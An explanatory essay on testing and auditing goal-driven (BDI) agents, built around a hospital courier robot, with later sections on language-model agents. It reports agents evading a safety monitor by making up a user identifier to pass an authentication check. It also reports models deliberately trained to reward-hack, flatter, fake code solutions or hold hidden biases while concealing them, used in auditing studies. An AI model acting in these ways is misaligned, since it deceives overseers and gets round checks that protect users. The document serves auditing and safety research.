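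The gold-mining tests missed one change, which reversed the order in which a miner told its teammates about the gold it had seen. This could affect which miner collected which gold. Huang and Alexander note that the change may not violate any requirement, in which case the mutant would count as equivalent to the original program. That rule is reasonable for finding faults, since testers can't investigate every harmless variation. But a tester who applied it to the courier would discard the evidence that plan order decides the route, unless a requirement covered the difference between the routes.

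### Searching for hard cases

Random tests may miss rare combinations, so a tester can use a program to search for them. Winikoff and Cranefield mention *evolutionary testing*, which uses a genetic algorithm to find challenging test cases. The program starts with random scenarios, scores each by how badly the agent does, and combines the hardest ones to make new scenarios.

For the courier, a scenario might specify the state of the corridor, the entries in the robot's records and the battery charge. If the score were the arrival time, the search would soon find a scenario that combines an old "corridor clear" entry with a blocked corridor, in which the robot arrives at minute 45. If the score counted only undelivered samples, both routes would score the same in every scenario where the sample arrived, so the score would not guide the search toward scenarios that made the robot late.

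A tester looking for bias might instead score the delay that a different route would have avoided. The courier would score 25 minutes when it takes a blocked corridor, but a robot that always took the ramp would also score 10 minutes whenever the corridor was clear. The score depends on whether the corridor was blocked, which neither robot knew when choosing, so a high score shows that a choice turned out badly but not whether it was a bad choice.

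### When the run succeeds

Winikoff and Cranefield distinguish a *successful* run, in which the agent achieves its goal, from a *correct* one, in which it behaves as its specification requires. A traffic controller could succeed in turning every light at a junction green, but that behaviour would be incorrect. An agent asked to route cars over a bridge closed by an accident behaves correctly if it fails. The program reports only success or failure, so somebody has to supply the specification before a test oracle can check correctness.

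When the corridor is clear, the courier delivers the sample at minute 10, which meets the deadline and is faster than going by the ramp. No ordinary oracle would reject this run, even though the robot took the same risk as when the corridor is blocked.

An oracle that checks the deadline will catch the blocked trips. If obstructions are as common in the tests as in the hospital, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten trips will arrive late. If the corridor were blocked only once in 1,000 trips, a tester would need about 3,000 trips for a 95% chance of seeing a late arrival. She might then correctly record the cause as a trolley in the corridor without fixing anything in the robot.

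If the written requirement is only that the sample arrives, even the late trips pass. An oracle compares behaviour with stated requirements, so it can't detect a preference that breaks none of them. A single run also doesn't show what the robot would have done with different plans, beliefs or goals, so a tester needs at least two runs to find out.

### Two paired tests

In software testing, *metamorphic testing* means comparing runs that should be related in a known way. The tester needs to know what should stay the same when she makes a particular change, but not the right answer for either run. The two tests below illustrate the method for the courier and are not published experiments.

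In the first, the tester swaps the order of the corridor and ramp plans and keeps everything else fixed. File order isn't a reason for preferring a route, so the choice should stay the same. For the Jason program, the results depend on the robot's records:

| Entries about the corridor | Original order | Swapped order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ramp | Ramp | Pass |
| `blocked(corridor)` | Ramp | Ramp | Pass |
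| `~blocked(corridor)` | Corridor | Ramp | Fail |
| Both | Corridor | Ramp | Fail |

A test that used only a new robot with no records would pass, because only one plan applies and the order of plans has no effect. The tester should use the unit tests to find cases where several plans apply, then swap the order of the plans in those cases. This takes far fewer tests than covering every run. The program with 21 goals and two plans for each has only 21 pairs to swap, although she may need to try each pair with several sets of beliefs.

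A failed test shows that file order decided the route, but the programmer may have chosen that order deliberately. For instance, the robot that collects garbage on Mars relies on its "do nothing" plan being last. In such a case, the tester could ask the programmer to write the reason for the order into the context conditions. If the agent selects plans at random, its choice may also change by chance, so the tester must run both versions many times and compare how often each route appears.

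A pass shows only that order didn't matter in the cases she tried. If the programmer gave the corridor plan a higher priority number, the robot would choose the corridor in both versions and pass every time, because its preference would now come from the number instead of the order. Swapping the order of plans also can't reveal a missing plan, such as the phone call to the porter.

In the second test, the tester keeps the evidence fixed and raises the importance of the goal. The robot may reasonably change its route, but its beliefs about the corridor should stay the same. The ordinary courier passes because nothing in its belief revision refers to its goals. A wishful courier might use Burgh and Melo's formula for wishful thinking in people. With δ, the penalty for departing from the evidence, set to 1 and a late delivery worth 0, the wishful courier's belief changes as follows when it considers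 the corridor:

| Value of an early delivery | Chance of a clear corridor, ordinary courier | Chance of a clear corridor, wishful courier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 70% | 86% |
| 2 | 70% | 95% |
| 4 | 70% | 99% |

The tester has to compare the beliefs before the robot moves, because a more important goal may change its route and therefore the evidence it collects. She should also compare the complete sets of beliefs, because wishful thinking in a BOID agent that puts desires first appears as a missing conclusion.

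The test result also depends on what evidence the tester gives the agent. Lorini's wishful thinker accepts bad news, so it would pass if the tester showed it a barrier. To detect the bias, she would have to give it no report about the corridor, or conflicting reports.

A pass on the second test is evidence that the goal's importance didn't affect the robot's beliefs in those situations, but it doesn't show that the beliefs are accurate. If a hopeful programmer wrote "corridor clear" into the initial beliefs, the robot would start with that belief at every level of importance.

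The two tests also detect different faults. The original courier fails the first test and passes the second, while a wishful courier that compares routes before choosing could pass the first and fail the second. A courier could also pass both tests and still be late too often for its owners. This would happen if the corridor were clear on 3 trips in 4 and the courier minimised its average time.

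## What can an audit recover from logs, explanations and behaviour?

An auditor usually has to explain a trip that has already happened, such as one where a sample reached the laboratory at minute 45, whereas a tester can set up a trip and run it again. How much of the courier robot's hidden bias the auditor can find depends on whether she has its records, can query it, or has only a list of where it went and when.

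### Reading the records

An auditor who stops the courier robot mid-trip can read its intentions directly, but after the trip the entries may be gone. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, considers it straightforward to find out what a BDI agent intended, because its program encodes its intentions explicitly and anybody can examine them. However, the courier's failure plan deletes `~blocked(corridor)` when the corridor turns out to be blocked, so an auditor who opens the database at minute 45 won't find the belief that sent the robot there.

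An auditor needs a log. Archibald and colleagues describe a proposal by Bremner and colleagues for a recorder that saves an agent's beliefs and the plans it executes in a form that people can read during a later investigation. *Event sourcing* is a general programming technique for keeping such a history, in which the program stores every change in order and never overwrites one. To recover the state at some past moment, the auditor starts from an empty database and replays the changes up to that moment.

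In Jason, the changes would include beliefs added and deleted, goals adopted, plans selected and actions attempted. The courier's late trip might leave this log:

```
minute  0   belief added      ~blocked(corridor)   source: self
minute  0   belief added      open(ramp)           source: self
minute  0   goal adopted      delivered
minute  0   plan selected     @corridor_route
minute 25   belief added      blocked(corridor)    source: percept
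minute 25   action failed     drive(corridor)
minute 25   belief deleted    ~blocked(corridor)
minute 25   goal adopted      delivered
minute 25   plan selected     @ramp_route
minute 45   action completed  hand_over(sample)
```

By replaying the first three lines, the auditor can recover the robot's beliefs at the moment it chose. The label "self" shows that the belief about the corridor was a stored note, not a sensor reading. Checking the two context conditions against these beliefs, she will find that both plans were applicable and that the corridor plan came first in the file. This gives her most of the diagnosis, but only if she has the file that the robot was running that day. If the programmer has since swapped the plans, the current file will lead her to expect the robot to have chosen the ramp.

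Some BDI languages discard information that an auditor would want. In CAN, the interpreter removes an intention once it can take no further step, and does not record whether the intention succeeded or failed. Archibald and colleagues extend CAN by giving each request an identifier and a status of pending, active, success or failure. They also estimate progress by dividing the agent's position on its current path through the goal-plan tree by the length of that path. The courier's full path has four items: the goal, the route plan, the drive and the hand-over. The estimate therefore puts the courier at 50% when it sets off for the corridor at minute 0, and at 50% again when it sets off for the ramp at minute 25. This helps a colleague who wants to know which step comes next, but it does not account for the deadline.

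The log above has no entry at minute 0 for the ramp plan, which was also applicable. A programmer could add one, because the selection function receives the applicable plans and could log them all before choosing. The entry would list both routes and mark the corridor as chosen, but give no reason, because the robot had none. However, an interpreter may save time by stopping at the first plan whose condition holds. It would then never test the ramp plan, so it would have no result to log.

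Because the robot has no plan for phoning the porter, the call would not appear in the logs under any of these arrangements, even after a thousand trips. To discover the omission, the auditor has to compare the logs with an outside source, such as a list of everything the robot can physically do.

### Asking the robot why

An agent with a log can also explain what it did. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) review ways to do this in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*. In the BDI version, which they credit to Harbers and colleagues, the log records the agent's past mental states and actions, and on request a program selects the beliefs and goals that explain a particular action. For example, the explanation could be that a boy opened the window because he believed someone was outside, or because he wanted to see who it was.

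For the courier, the program could start at the action `drive(corridor)` and work up the goal-plan tree. The action belongs to the corridor plan, which serves the goal "delivered", so one answer is that the robot wanted to deliver the sample. Another, from the plan's context condition, is that the robot believed the corridor was clear. Both answers are true, but neither explains why the robot didn't take the ramp, because the ramp plan serves the same goal and its condition also held. If the ramp had been closed, the program could have found that by checking the ramp plan's condition. Because the ramp was open, the tree contains no further explanation for the choice.

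Winikoff, Dignum and Sidorenko's *Why Bad Coffee?* (2021) fills this gap with *valuings*, statements of what the agent prefers. A courier with a valuing could answer that it took the corridor because it prefers a good chance of arriving at minute 10 to the certainty of arriving at minute 20, and its owners could then disagree with that preference. In a later survey, Winikoff and Sidorenko found that people were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings.

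People may prefer an explanation that doesn't help them much. Sado and colleagues report that Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations helped users predict what an agent would do. The explanations users rated as good were not necessarily the ones that helped.

To be accurate, a valuing must also affect the agent's choice. Suppose the courier's programmer keeps the plans in their old order and adds the valuing "early arrival matters most" for the explanation program to use. The robot's reason for taking the corridor will then sound sensible but be false, because file order still decides the route. Sado and colleagues call explanations *post-hoc* if they don't have to follow the reasoning that led to the decision. An auditor can check for this by swapping the order of the plans. The robot would then take the ramp, and the explanation program would have to justify the slower route by saying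 that early arrival matters most.

Other agents explain themselves without being asked. Under *goal-driven autonomy*, an agent predicts the states that its plan should produce, compares them with what happens, and generates an explanation when the two differ. The ARTUE system infers what hidden condition could have caused the difference, then adopts new goals to deal with it. A courier robot built this way might infer that there was a trolley in the corridor. On the 7 trips in 10 when the corridor is clear, the robot takes the same risk but generates no explanation, because its prediction was correct.

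### What would have changed its mind?

If the auditor has only the robot's behaviour, she has to infer its intentions. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say that BDI frameworks usually treat intention as a basic notion. They instead define it through the reasons for a choice. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome if a different action would have been just as good for the agent had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

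In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure of getting the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still want to start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that the fire would destroy it.

The formal version compares the agent's *policy* π, its rule for choosing actions, with an alternative policy π′:

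E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed in W as it would be under π].

Here U is the agent's utility, Y is a set of outcomes, and W is a set of settings, or ways that chance might turn out. In the full definition, each outcome has its own set of settings. The left side is the utility the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if it got the outcomes in Y regardless. Neither Y nor W may contain anything unnecessary, which keeps side effects such as Alice's car out of Y.

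Suppose a courier compares its routes and values a 10-minute delivery at 1, a 20-minute delivery at 0.5 and a 45-minute delivery at 0. The corridor is then worth 0.7 and the ramp 0.5, so it takes the corridor. We can test two outcomes:

- If the ramp also got the sample there at minute 10 whenever the corridor was clear, the ramp would be worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. This is more than 0.7, so the courier intends the early arrivals.
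- If the ramp also got it there at minute 45 whenever the corridor was blocked, the ramp would be worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.35. This is less than 0.7, so the courier doesn't intend the late ones.

This calculation requires the agent's utilities, which an outside auditor doesn't know. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition based on whether the agent changes its policy when the outcome is fixed. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that maximises its expected utility however the outcome is fixed and departs from its usual policy only for a strict gain.

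CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the right-hand end of each level, illustrates the behavioural test. When researchers put the coin directly in front of a trained agent, it carried on to the end of the level as before, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

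The same test would distinguish two couriers that both take the corridor on every trip. If the auditor makes the ramp as fast as a clear corridor and updates the robots' information to match, the courier that compares routes moves to the ramp. The one that takes the first applicable plan still enters the corridor, so the auditor can conclude that it wasn't taking the corridor for speed.

She might also arrange for a nurse to take the sample to the laboratory. The goal in the courier's Jason program is purely procedural, so the robot would still drive there. By the behavioural definition, the robot doesn't intend the sample to be delivered, although its log lists "delivered" as a goal. Both findings are useful, because the log records which goal triggered the plan and the experiment shows that achieving the goal early doesn't change what the robot does.

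It can be hard to guarantee an outcome without changing anything else. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so a naive reading of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the prompt named C-4, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. An auditor who told the courier robot that the ramp was unusually fast could make a similar mistake if the message also reset its belief about the corridor.

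The definition also excludes some effects that an auditor may care about. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects its utility. A courier whose utility depends only on arrival time therefore cannot intend to wake patients, even if it wakes many of them.

### Comparing the agent with the best and the worst

Cano Córdoba's measure doesn't use the agent's utility. It compares how likely the agent made an event with how likely it could have made it. He represents the surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, a model in which each action leads from one state to the next with known probabilities. From a given state, let P_max be the probability of the event if the agent does everything it can to bring it about, P_min the probability if it does everything it can to avoid it, and P_agent the probability under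 its actual policy. Then

agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

Agency measures how much the agent could affect whether the event happens. The intention quotient runs from 0, for an agent that did its best to avoid the event, to 1, for one that did its best to cause it. Cano Córdoba averages the quotients over a series of states and gives more weight to states with more agency, since conduct matters little where the agent had almost no influence.

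He applied this to a simulated accident in which a car hits a pedestrian at a crossing. A parked truck blocked the view and a puddle made the road slippery. He required an average agency of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion, and took a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. For the accident itself, the quotient was 0.73 but the agency was only 0.18, because the car could do little about the collision by then. The method therefore generated variations, with a drier road, a clear view or a more cautious pedestrian, and calculated what the car's policy would have done in each. He tried three drivers:

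| Driver | Scenarios examined | Agency | Intention quotient | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.52 | 0.86 | Intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.64 | 0.53 | Undecided |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 | Not intentional |

These answers are right, but Cano Córdoba designed the drivers and the accident himself, and he calls the thresholds arbitrary but reasonable. He notes that a fuller validation would compare the results with people's judgements of the same drivers.

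For a courier that always takes the corridor, the measure gives these results:

| Event | Policies compared | Agency | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving at minute 10 | Corridor, ramp | 0.7 | 1 |
| Missing the deadline | Corridor, ramp | 0.3 | 1 |
| Missing the deadline | Corridor, ramp, staying put | 1 | 0.3 |

By Cano Córdoba's thresholds, the top row is evidence that the courier intends to arrive early. But the quotient depends only on the policy, so it is the same for a courier that values speed and one that follows the same policy because it takes the first plan in the file.

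The other two rows describe the same conduct. With only the two routes to compare, the courier did the most it could to be late. If it could also have stayed at the pick-up point all day, its quotient drops to 0.3. Neither result supports a conclusion under Cano Córdoba's thresholds, but the quotient depends heavily on which alternatives the auditor counts. He makes this choice an explicit part of the method. In the car example, he excluded policies that stopped the car when no pedestrian was within 15 metres.

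The measure also ignores what the agent believes. He imagines a car that tries to obey the speed limit but misreads 30 signs as 80, so it appears to intend to speed, but only in slow areas. He argues that the result is still useful for assigning responsibility, because the fault is systematic and other road users face the same danger whether or not the car intends to speed. That seems reasonable if the question is whether the manufacturer should answer for the car. But whoever repairs the car needs to know that it misreads the signs, and a log of its beliefs would show that immediately.

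### Is there a goal to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure objectively whether an agent is pursuing a goal. They mainly criticise a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which rates an agent as more goal-directed the better its behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it is optimising for something. The standard illustration is a mouse that keeps moving through a maze towards some cheese.

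Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether it wants to eat now or secure the cheese for later. In general, a goal with several conditions is hard to distinguish from the same goal with one more condition added. They also imagine a maze with no cheese, where every path is equally good and wandering looks the same as searching. Cano Córdoba's measure can handle this case because it would give an agency of zero. Two mice that must each guess what the other will do are a harder case. The calculations then grow exponentially, and the simplifying assumptions that make them manageable also limit which goals the auditor can find.

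Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the agent doesn't help, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence for the general claim, because the result could be due to the classifiers, as they acknowledge, and the failure of two kinds of classifier on raw weights doesn't show that every method would fail.

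Much of this objection doesn't apply to a goal that somebody has written into a BDI program. The auditor can find the entry `delivered` without a classifier. She can establish that it causes the robot's behaviour, because without that goal the interpreter has no event to match with a delivery plan and the robot stays where it is. She can also read some details of the goal from the program, such as whether it includes the deadline.

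An audit can't always establish what an agent's goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that a goal depends partly on the world outside the agent. For example, a mouse may be looking for cheese but be aware only of looking for something yellow. The Gwendolen version of the courier robot adds the belief `delivered` after its own hand-over action. An auditor can't tell from that word whether the robot's goal is for the laboratory to have the sample or only for the robot to have let go of it.

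The objection is strongest against attempts to measure a hidden bias, which by definition has no entry of its own. On ordinary trips, the courier's behaviour fits a preference for speed, for corridors, or for whatever the programmer listed first, and none of these is obviously the robot's "real" goal. But an auditor with the code can learn enough to repair the robot without choosing one. She can swap the order of the plans, see the route change, and report that file order caused it.

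### Agents that check themselves

An agent could also audit its own choices before acting on them. Lewis and Sarkadi (2023), in *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, propose an architecture for this. It adds a separate layer to a standard learning agent, which builds models of the agent and its surroundings, uses them to examine what the agent is about to do, and can block an action or change what the agent learns. They describe four tiers, each adding to the one before:

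| Tier | What the agent can do | What the courier might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask "what if" about a proposed action, and block it | Predict a late arrival and refuse to enter the corridor |
| 2 | Learn and update its models from experience | Notice that it is late on 3 corridor trips in 10 |
| 3 | Propose several different ways forward | Suggest the ramp, or asking a porter |
| 4 | Restate what it has learned in a new form | Turn a list of late trips into a rule about when trolleys appear |

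Lewis and Sarkadi distinguish deliberation, which is thinking out a decision, from reflection, which places the deliberating agent in a wider context and requires it to form concepts about itself and its situation. They claim that ordinary BDI deliberation is not reflection, but allow that PRS and BDI systems can perform *procedural reflection*, in which an agent follows fixed instructions for choosing how to deliberate. A survey they cite found just one paper that had implemented reflection in a BDI agent, and that was only procedural reflection.

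The distinction fits the courier well. Its interpreter reasons about corridors, ramps and samples, but nothing in its records represents its habit of always entering a corridor listed as clear. It could reconsider its intention at every metre without detecting this habit. The claim is less convincing as a limit on BDI agents in general. A programmer could give the courier beliefs about its own late trips and a plan that responds to them, and Lewis and Sarkadi say that BDI architectures do not exclude reflection. Whether such a plan counts as reflection or more deliberation depends largely on how much the agent has to work out for itself.

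Lewis and Sarkadi sketch the architecture and list research challenges, but report no test results. Some of its parts already existed in working form. For example, they cite Winfield and colleagues, who gave robots "consequence engines" that simulate an action's consequences and stop the robot if they are unacceptable. This work supports the idea of a layer that can veto actions, but not the further claim that an agent could form useful new concepts about its own conduct.

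A test on the courier would have to include a case where the reflective layer's own model is wrong, because a layer that relied on the same out-of-date entry would approve the corridor every time. With a record of past trips, the layer could forecast the 3-in-10 chance of being late, but it would block the corridor only if its programmer had set a limit below that. She could leave this limit undocumented, as the order of the plans is.

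## Do these checks still work when a language model supplies the goals or plans?

Most of the checks so far require someone to read the courier's program. A language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, can take over parts of that program. It can turn a porter's message into a belief, propose a goal, or write a delivery plan. People can read the model's output, but they can't read why it produced that output rather than another. That depends on the model's *weights*, the huge set of numbers adjusted during training, which aren't labelled with preferences such as "prefer the corridor".

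### What the model supplies

Agiollo and Omicini reviewed 98 papers that put machine learning into BDI agents, or into agents with similar parts, and 50 of those papers use language models. Most of the papers, 81, cover representing beliefs, planning, or both. Only 7 cover revising beliefs, and only 3 cover filtering, the step where an agent decides which options to commit to. They found none on generating those options.

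A learned component interferes least with the earlier checks when it supplies only beliefs. In a Jason system by Montagna and colleagues, which the survey describes, a learned decision tree suggests an action by adding a belief, and the agent then decides whether to follow the suggestion or use knowledge that experts wrote. Similarly, the courier could use a language model to turn a porter's message, "They were moving the last trolley when I left," into the belief `~blocked(corridor)`. The plans, their conditions and their order are still in the file, so a tester can run the same unit tests and swap the same plans. Model checking also still works, because AJPF already feeds the program random reports from outside, and a proof that covers every combination of reports also covers any report the language model produces.

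The proof doesn't show that the reports are true. The porter was guessing, but the database records the guess as fact. Agiollo and Omicini warn that neural networks can be overconfident, and suggest that agents store such beliefs with probabilities. The courier's goal could also influence the belief if the model's prompt mentions that the sample is urgent. A tester can check for this by sending the same message many times, marked "urgent" in some runs and "routine" in others, and comparing how often the model lists the corridor as clear.

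Language models can also supply goals. In two 2025 frameworks, one by Frering and colleagues and one by Gatti and colleagues, a person talks to a BDI agent in ordinary language, a language model extracts the goals, and the agent finds plans for them by purely symbolic means. Suppose a nurse tells the courier, "Get this to the lab quickly, they need it in half an hour." The model might write `delivered`, which omits the deadline, or "delivered within 10 minutes", which adds a reason to prefer the corridor. Either mistake is recorded in the goal, and the nurse can correct it before the robot moves.

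Models are most often asked for plans. The survey counts 62 papers on planning, and in 51 of them the learned component generates plans from scratch. If the model writes in AgentSpeak, an inspector can check each plan as before, but she has to repeat the check for every new plan. She may also find nothing wrong, because the choice between options can happen inside the model before the interpreter receives a plan. For example, if the model submits only a plan that uses the corridor, it has already excluded the ramp. The interpreter then has nothing to choose between, so swapping the order of the plans has no effect.

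Ichida and colleagues went further and built an agent whose beliefs, plans and intentions are all text, which neural networks process and filter. A designer can likewise prompt a language model to state its beliefs, desires and intentions before it acts. The resulting log looks like a BDI agent's, but changing an entry may not change what the model does. Deleting "corridor clear" from the Jason program's database makes the corridor plan inapplicable, whereas a language model may take the corridor even after somebody deletes "I believe the corridor is clear" from its prompt. Until a test shows that editing the sentence changes the route, an auditor should treat the sentence as an explanation that may have had no part in the decision.

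Tests that compare behaviour still work, because they need only inputs and outputs. A tester can list the corridor first in the prompt on some trips and the ramp first on others. Since a language model's answers vary, she has to repeat each version. If the model took the corridor on 70 of 100 trips with the corridor listed first, and on 50 of 100 with the ramp first, the difference would be about three standard errors, and the order would probably be affecting the choice. But she can no longer tell when she has tested enough, because nobody can count the branches of a goal-plan tree that the model generates as it runs.

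Designers can still use a form of formal proof if they assume nothing about the model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AgentVerify that treats the language model as a component whose output could be anything, inside a program with a finite number of states. For the courier, the checker would try every available route as if the model had proposed it. If the robot never enters the corridor without believing it clear, whatever the model proposes, then that property holds regardless of the model's weights. This seems to me the most useful of the checks that still work, but it only limits what the robot may do. When both routes are allowed, the model could choose the corridor every time without violating the property.

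### Checking a goal before the agent adopts it

Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, proposes using the BDI design to decide where checks belong. A generative model may suggest beliefs and draft plans, but the surrounding program uses explicit rules to decide what to adopt. Before a candidate goal becomes an intention, an *adoption filter* tests whether the goal is feasible or asks a person to approve it. After adoption, an *execution monitor* checks whether conditions still support the intention, and a *reconsideration policy* sets when the agent may plan again.

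His example is an agent that looks after electric service vehicles. When one overheats, a model suggests a cause and some actions. Other components check the suggestions against known hazards and simulate the outcome. If the predicted risk exceeds a set limit, the agent may reduce the vehicle's power, which is reversible. If any check fails, it does nothing to the vehicle and alerts a person.

For the courier, a filter could require a 95% chance of delivery within 30 minutes. If the model proposes the corridor, the filter looks up the odds, finds 70%, and rejects the proposal. A major advantage of checking here is that nobody has to know why the model chose the corridor. The filter works equally well on proposals from a language model, a programmer or a random choice.

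The filter can check only the proposals it receives, though. If the language model never suggests phoning the porter, the filter can't approve that option. If the hospital lowered the requirement to 60%, both routes would pass, and the choice between them would depend on the model's preference. The designers could require the model to submit several candidates, with a forecast for each, and log the ones it didn't recommend. That would make the courier more like Holland's overt model, although the language model could still pad its list with alternatives that nobody would choose.

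Nowaczyk's proposal is a design argument, not an experiment. It also relies heavily on filtering, a part of the agent where learned components have had little study. Agiollo and Omicini found three papers on filtering, all of which filter implicitly, inside a neural network. They suggest pairing a learned generator of options with a symbolic check of each option, much like Nowaczyk's proposal.

### Translating a model's plans into logic

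Most plans that language models write are in ordinary language, which a model checker can't process. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to translate the plans. The language model takes a description of the situation, the possible actions, the goal and the plan. It then produces a *Kripke structure*, a map of states and the steps between them, and a formula requiring that the goal eventually hold. The model checker NuSMV tests whether the plan satisfies the formula.

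They used a simplified version of the plan-verification task in PlanBench, a standard set of planning problems, in which the only question is whether a plan is valid. They also asked the same models to judge the plans directly, without any formal step. The F1 score in the table combines the share of accepted plans that were valid with the share of valid plans that were accepted:

| Model and method | No usable verdict | Accuracy on the rest | F1 on the rest |
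|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, formal translation | 34.61% | 52.06% | 51.48 |
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 0% | 80.37% | 79.95 |
| GPT-5, formal translation | 6.87% | 95.89% | 96.30 |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65 |

The formal route did worse than direct judgement with both models. If we count an unusable verdict as wrong, GPT-5's accuracy with translation falls to about 89%, and the method took three times as long as asking GPT-5 directly. Ramani and colleagues defend it because a direct judgement carries no formal guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the translated plan, and they report that some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully reflecting the intent of the original plan.

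In the courier example, a translation could pass the check and still omit conditions that matter. A language model might translate the corridor plan as "drive through the corridor, after which the robot is at the laboratory", and the goal as "eventually delivered". NuSMV would correctly approve this, although the translation leaves out both the obstruction and the deadline. By leaving out the obstruction, it repeats the programmer's earlier optimistic assumption about the corridor.

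Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of how people specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in language-model agents, and they consider translation the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations into a formal planning language had valid syntax, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 on PlanBench suggests that newer models may do much better. According to the survey, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, which is more than enough for the courier's two-action plans, but a realistic software task can take hundreds.

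A language model can criticise the plan directly, which avoids the need for translation. Dantas and colleagues warn that a model that produces unsafe plans can also justify them when it reviews its own work. They cite another survey for this and offer no experiment, but it is plausible. If the courier's model wrongly treats the corridor as clear when planning, it will probably make the same mistake when reviewing the plan. GPT-5 had an excellent score as a direct judge, but the plans came from a dataset, so the score doesn't show how well it reviews its own.

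Another option is to block unsafe actions. The survey reports a study of two models tested on simulated customer transactions, in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one approach, they looked for another, such as making up a user's identifier to get past an authentication check. Similarly, if a filter required the belief `better(corridor, ramp)`, a courier with a language model might get past it by adding that belief.

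Blocking works better when the agent has an alternative action. The Agent-C system makes the model generate a permitted action in place of a forbidden one. This raised GPT-5's rule compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task score from 66.1% to 70.6%. These results may not hold in other settings. Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims, including those about translation and the downsides of blocking.

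### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

None of these methods reveals what the model itself prefers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could discover this. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), they trained a language model using an exploitable *reward model*, a flawed program for scoring answers during training. The planted objective was *reward hacking*, which means pursuing a high score in ways that the people who set up the scoring didn't want. The researchers also trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it.

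That result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and four teams, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with a language model that investigates by itself. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four models for each behaviour, combining two methods of planting it with two methods of training the model not to confess, for a total of 56 models.

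The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was auditing. In most configurations it also had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts at each model with each tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour:

| Extra tool | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
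| Many prompts that make the model write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| Many automatically written openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools all work from outside the model, but tools that look inside helped with some models. One of the planted behaviours was scepticism towards laws regulating AI. In one version of that model, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, and in 8 of 16 with a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret. So looking inside can sometimes reveal a preference in the weights. But in another model, which faked solutions to programming problems, the same kind of tool returned features about the format of such problems, and the investigator still asked only general questions about code.

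Asking the model to be honest hindered the investigation, because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have and the investigator wasted time on them. *Spilling the Beans* instead trains models to report their own objectives. With either approach, an auditor needs some independent evidence before she believes a confession, as she does before she believes the courier's explanation of its route.

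How the models were trained affected the investigator's success as much as the tool did. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. The rate was 22.2% for models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that planting a fault can also damage the model. A "model organism" is a model that researchers deliberately give a known fault. Wang and colleagues studied 80 models that another team had trained to follow a secret rule when making decisions such as whether to buy a car. Those models had learned to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and one of them gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. An auditor who failed to find that model's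 rule would have learned little about hidden rules. Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 by a gentler method, and the models that recovered the most general ability also tended to become easier to read with a tool that decodes their intermediate layers into words.

They then planted three biases in models that answer medical questions, including a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. That tendency is both unfairness between groups and a hidden preference. They measured each bias with pairs of cases that differ only in the feature that triggers it, the same idea as swapping the courier's plans. They knew which feature to change because they had chosen it, but an auditor with an unfamiliar model would have to guess.

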